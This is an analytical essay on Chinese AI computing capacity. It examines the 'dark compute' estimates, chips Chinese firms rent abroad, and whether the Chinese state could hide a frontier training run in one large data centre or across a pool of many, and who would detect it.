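In April 2026, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, compared the industry ministry's total of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ministry's total was more than 6,000 times larger. According to the article, some experts saw the gap as a sign that China might have a "dark pool", a huge reserve of unknown computing power.

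The comparison mixes two kinds of arithmetic. The Top500 measures 64-bit operations, which scientific simulations need and which AI chips perform much more slowly than 16-bit ones. The Chinese total would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard, according to the article's own estimate. That reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700.

Most of the remaining gap arises because the Top500 lists only individual machines whose owners submit them, while the ministry adds up AI capacity across the whole country. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has said that China stopped submitting its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. China may well have secret supercomputers, but they would be a separate matter from the 1,882 EFLOPS, which the government announced itself.

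By the same method, the United States would appear to have a dark pool. The five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 14,000 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 7,800 times the listed speed of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the ranking. Yet analysts could estimate the size of those fleets from company disclosures and chip sales.

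### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The computing capacity that Chinese companies can use abroad is a larger blind spot. ChinaTalk estimates that they can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, and it includes newer Nvidia chips than Chinese companies can legally buy at home. Epoch AI leaves rented foreign capacity out of its totals for China, and the Chinese platforms monitor capacity inside the country.

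According to a ChinaTalk article, Chinese companies probably cannot use these chips for large-scale training because of the delay in communicating over such distances. A commenter disagreed and thought Chinese restrictions on exporting data were the more likely obstacle. The commenter is probably right about the delay, since a run entirely at one foreign site only has to receive its training data and send back the finished model. The foreign provider's staff would be best placed to notice such a run, and the American licensing rule of November 2026 now gives many of those providers a reason to find out who their customers are.

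## Whether China could pool state computing for a concealed run

If China's government wanted to train a frontier model secretly in China, it could take over one large data centre or use some of the chips in many. The national computing network makes using many centres seem attractive, because taking a small share of each centre's chips might not look unusual at any of them.

### How many chips the pool would need

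A 90-day training run of Grok 4's size needs 160,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. That is about 7% of China's official national total, but 16% of Epoch AI's lower estimate for the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI study of smuggling implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share 8%.

Chinese chips would probably do worse than 40%. The best guide is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the food-delivery company Meituan released on June 30, 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) called it the largest model so far to be trained fully on Chinese-made chips. Meituan used more than 50,000 of them but did not say which type. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) infers from a remark about the chips' memory that they were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something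 similar.

Cunningham estimates that LongCat-2.0 took about 10^25 FLOP and 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computing. At the same efficiency, a 90-day run of that size would need

50 × 1.7 million chip-days ÷ 90 days ≈ 940,000 chips

That equals about 360,000 H100s, more than twice the first estimate. The run would need more 910Bs than Huawei had sold by March 2026, which Epoch AI puts at about 600,000. The newer Ascend 910C is about twice as fast, so the run would need around 470,000 of them, half of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by then.

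This calculation depends on guesses about efficiency, because Meituan has not published the length of the run or the utilisation it achieved. Cunningham assumed 30% utilisation, based on an earlier Huawei run on about 6,000 chips, and assumed that failures and restarts left 40–75% of the time for useful training. China also has Nvidia chips, some of which would run more efficiently. A reasonable range for the pool is therefore 160,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, or 7–16% of the official total.

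### Few Chinese sites come close

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, because they worked from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate its power capacity, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill it.

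A training run of Grok 4's size would take the Horinger site alone about six months at 40% utilisation, or about 13 months at LongCat-2.0's estimated efficiency. A fourth building should raise the site's capacity to about 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That would shorten the run to between five and ten months.

After a broad search of Chinese sites, Cottier and Bye found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's Bayin campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's site at Wuhu in the east. Two sites of Horinger's size could finish the run in three to seven months. A pool of two or three large sites is therefore much more plausible than one of hundreds of small ones.

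A pool of smaller sites would need many more of them. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs is equivalent to about 7,600 H100s, so the pool would take 21 such clusters under the first estimate and 47 under the second. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips at the end of 2025. Some are much larger than that, but a pool that avoided the biggest sites would still need a large share of the rest.

### Mixing different chips

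Chinese data centres use chips from many makers, with different software and number formats. Cunningham writes that these chips "cannot simply be combined" into one tightly synchronised cluster, and finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on chips from several makers.

The strongest evidence that China could pool state computing comes from *H2* (Tang, Li et al., 2025), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The team trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips, 256 from each of four unnamed makes. They wrote software that gives all the chips a common programming interface and lets them send data directly to one another. They used pipeline parallelism, assigning each make its own layers of the model.

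Mixing chips sometimes increased training speed. Tang and colleagues assigned the early layers, which need more memory, to chips with plenty of it, and the later layers to chips with less. The combined cluster processed 4% more text per second than the four separate groups in total, using a batch four times as large as each group had used alone. With the original batch size, it was 23% slower than the separate groups.

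They also checked whether the different chips produced similar results. During 300 training steps with a smaller model, each chip's prediction error stayed within about 1.2% of an Nvidia A100's on average. This result is encouraging, but a frontier run lasts many thousands of steps, and small differences could build up.

The largest mixture in these tests had 2,432 chips of two makes, while a pool for a frontier run would need hundreds of thousands of chips. *HETHUB* (2024) describes an earlier system that used 768 accelerators, 128 of them from AMD. Even closely related chips need special treatment. *ETH* (2026) tests a method for dividing a model among three variants of Huawei's 910B, which differ in speed and memory.

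The state could avoid most of this difficulty by using only Huawei's chips, but the software would still be a problem. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that developers often describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to move their training code onto it and keep it running. The software seems to have improved since then. Meituan reports in *LongCat-2.0* that the model's training run never had to go back to an earlier version after a serious error. Officials still see a gap. On a tour of data centres in May 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for domestic technology to move from "usable" to "easy to use" (Trivium China, *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout*, 2026).

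### Joining distant sites

China's most ambitious claim about long-distance training is that computing centres joined by an experimental network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. Liu Yunjie, the project's director, made the claim to a state-run newspaper, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer*. The network, called the Future Network Test Facility or CENI, links 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre.

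In the network's best-documented test, it carried 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). That works out at 100 gigabits a second. Liu also said that training a model with about 100 billion parameters across distant sites requires more than 500,000 rounds, each taking about 16 seconds on the network. At that pace, the training would last about three months.

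The 16 seconds may cover only the time needed to send data. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes, which takes exactly 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. If that is what Liu meant, a trillion-parameter model would need 160 seconds for each exchange, compared with perhaps ten seconds of calculation. Conventional training could not then come close to 98% efficiency without much faster links. China Daily does not give the number of chips for the training figure, so the claim is weak evidence that the network could support a frontier run.

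Other Chinese tests are better documented but small. China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 120 kilometres of fibre, and MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports that the run was more than 95% as efficient as training at one site. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested training on 64 Ascend 910B chips at three sites, linked at 3.2 terabits a second over 120 kilometres. Only pipeline traffic had to travel between the sites. Changing the order in which the chips worked reduced waiting by up to 79% and made each step about 9% faster.

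The distance in these tests is roughly that between Horinger and Ulanqab, two of China's largest sites, so joining them looks technically realistic if they have compatible chips. The connection would need a lot of network capacity. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes an American network with more than 138 terabits a second of total capacity for just five AI sites.

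Training that exchanges updates less often would need far less bandwidth. In the earlier two-site example, a trillion-parameter model needed an average of 3.2 gigabits a second, about 3% of the rate in CENI's transfer test. Slow links are therefore a weaker obstacle than they first appear, although the state would need more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. No published test appears to have combined distant sites, different makes of chip and more than a few thousand accelerators.

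### Idle chips and scarce chips

Pooling would displace the least other work if the state could use idle chips, and many seemed to be idle in 2025. *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) reported that many centres were running at 20–30% of capacity. Their builders had expected state companies and agencies to buy computing power, but too few did. If the official utilisation rate of 71.4% for all computing facilities also applied to AI chips, about 630,000 H100-equivalents would have been free in June 2026, enough for even the larger pool.

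Much of that capacity would be hard to use. Some chips are probably old, small clusters lack fast links, and centres may keep spare capacity for their busiest hours. The official rate may also count any unrented chip, even one that would not stay free for months.

The chips best suited to training are now scarce. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling them abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and names memory as the main limit on production. The pool would use chips equal to between 18% and 41% of a year's production for three months.

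Chinese AI companies would notice such a loss. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, had an allocation of only about 16,000 Huawei chips in July 2026, according to remarks attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Under the smaller estimate, the pool would need about 210,000 Ascend 910Cs, about 13 times as many. But the state could spread the loss across many companies or blame delivery delays, which would be believable in a shortage.

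The national network could help without linking chips at different sites. Cunningham points out that other makes of chip can handle experiments, fine-tuning and inference, which leaves large Ascend clusters free for the main training run. The state could therefore move ordinary jobs from one big site to half-empty centres elsewhere, freeing that site for the secret run. Small centres could also generate answers for reinforcement learning. These arrangements would use scattered capacity much better than trying to synchronise it, and each transfer would look like routine work for a scheduling platform.

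### One large site under a cover purpose

Using a single site avoids most of the technical problems. Huawei already owns more than 100,000 chips at Horinger, nearly all of one type. The government could describe a secret run there as a service for users or as lawful training of a different model. Cottier and Bye note that the campus probably has a variety of users, so unfamiliar work would not stand out.

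Satellite images would do little to expose this disguise. Cottier and Bye could tell that buildings were operating because moving fans left coloured traces in the images and vapour rose from a cooling tower. Those signs would be the same whether the chips were training a model or serving users.

One site is clearly enough for a smaller run. Cunningham estimates that pretraining Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of 2026, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of Grok 4's total. The estimate is rough because Moonshot, the developer, has not published how much data it used. Horinger could do that much computing in about three weeks at LongCat-2.0's efficiency. A state that could build a dangerous model with so little computing would have no reason to pool centres.

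A secret programme, including its experiments, would take much longer than the final run alone. The site would need a believable cover story for much of a year, and its usual customers would need capacity elsewhere.

New and larger sites will make the single-site option easier. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. DeepSeek also plans to build in Inner Mongolia. Forkast describes a 1-gigawatt project at Ulanqab, and *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new centre in the region. Each of those chips has about half the rated speed of an H100, so the plan would add a site with about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

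### Who would know

The table compares the people and organisations likely to notice each kind of run, assuming that the pool uses at least twenty centres and that the state has told most of them nothing about the pool's purpose.

| Who might notice | One large site | A pool of many centres |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and their engineers | One company's staff | Staff at every centre, under several owners |
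| National monitoring staff | One site that stays busy | Use rising at many sites at about the same time |
| Local governments | One | Many, some of which back the centres |
| Telecom companies | Little unusual traffic | Repeated transfers between the same centres |
| Huawei's support engineers | A team at one site | Probably teams at many sites |
| Customers who lose chips | A few, who each lose a lot | Many, who each lose less |
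| Foreign analysts using satellites | A known site in operation | Little or no change at any site |

A pool leaves more traces inside China. Telecom companies would have to provide the links between sites, and network equipment can record what passes over them. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a Huawei device monitored this traffic in real time. Local governments might ask why a centre they had supported was suddenly full but earning little. If a city collects data as detailed as Xiamen's, its records would also show a new customer, or a large gap between the capacity used and the capacity rented.

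The government has ways to deal with these records. It runs the two national monitoring platforms, can order officials and state-owned companies to keep quiet, and could give each centre a different explanation. The National Data Administration's platform covers only part of the country's capacity, so some sites would not appear on it. But the government would have to keep many separate records consistent, including contracts, electricity bills and reports to cities and provinces. The network makes this harder because its purpose is to show what computing capacity each centre has and how much is free.

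More sites also mean more chances for a leak, as with a run split across several hosts. If each of 40 centres had an independent 2% chance of revealing the run, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 55%. The true chances are unknown, and they would not be fully independent because an order from Beijing would affect all the centres at once.

Information about Chinese computing has leaked before. Liang's figure for DeepSeek's allocation came from a private investor meeting whose transcript spread online within weeks. A government would protect a secret programme much more strictly than a company protects an investor meeting, but the leak shows that many people outside the engineering team are interested in how scarce chips are allocated.

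Foreign analysts can also learn a lot from public documents. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, about half of them operating, and 856 organisations involved in the build-out. At least 88 of those organisations had documented links to the military, the defence industry or entities under American sanctions. At Horinger, a local government announcement about a completed building helped Epoch AI estimate when the building would start operating. Such documents show where the chips are and who is involved, but rarely what the chips are computing. For example, LongCat-2.0's developer announced its training run, but outsiders are still inferring which chips it used.

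There appears to be no public evidence that China has pooled computing centres for a secret frontier run. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers outside China mostly count buildings and chips, and a run in existing centres would not change either count.

Without foreign inspectors, one large site looks like the better choice for a state that wants to hide a run, because it needs fewer people and no untested way of joining centres. A large site would be riskier with inspectors in the country, because China seems to have only a few as large as Horinger and inspectors would visit those first. A pool would spread the run across dozens of less obvious places, but it would need more chips, expose the run to more witnesses and require joining centres at a scale that nobody has publicly shown.
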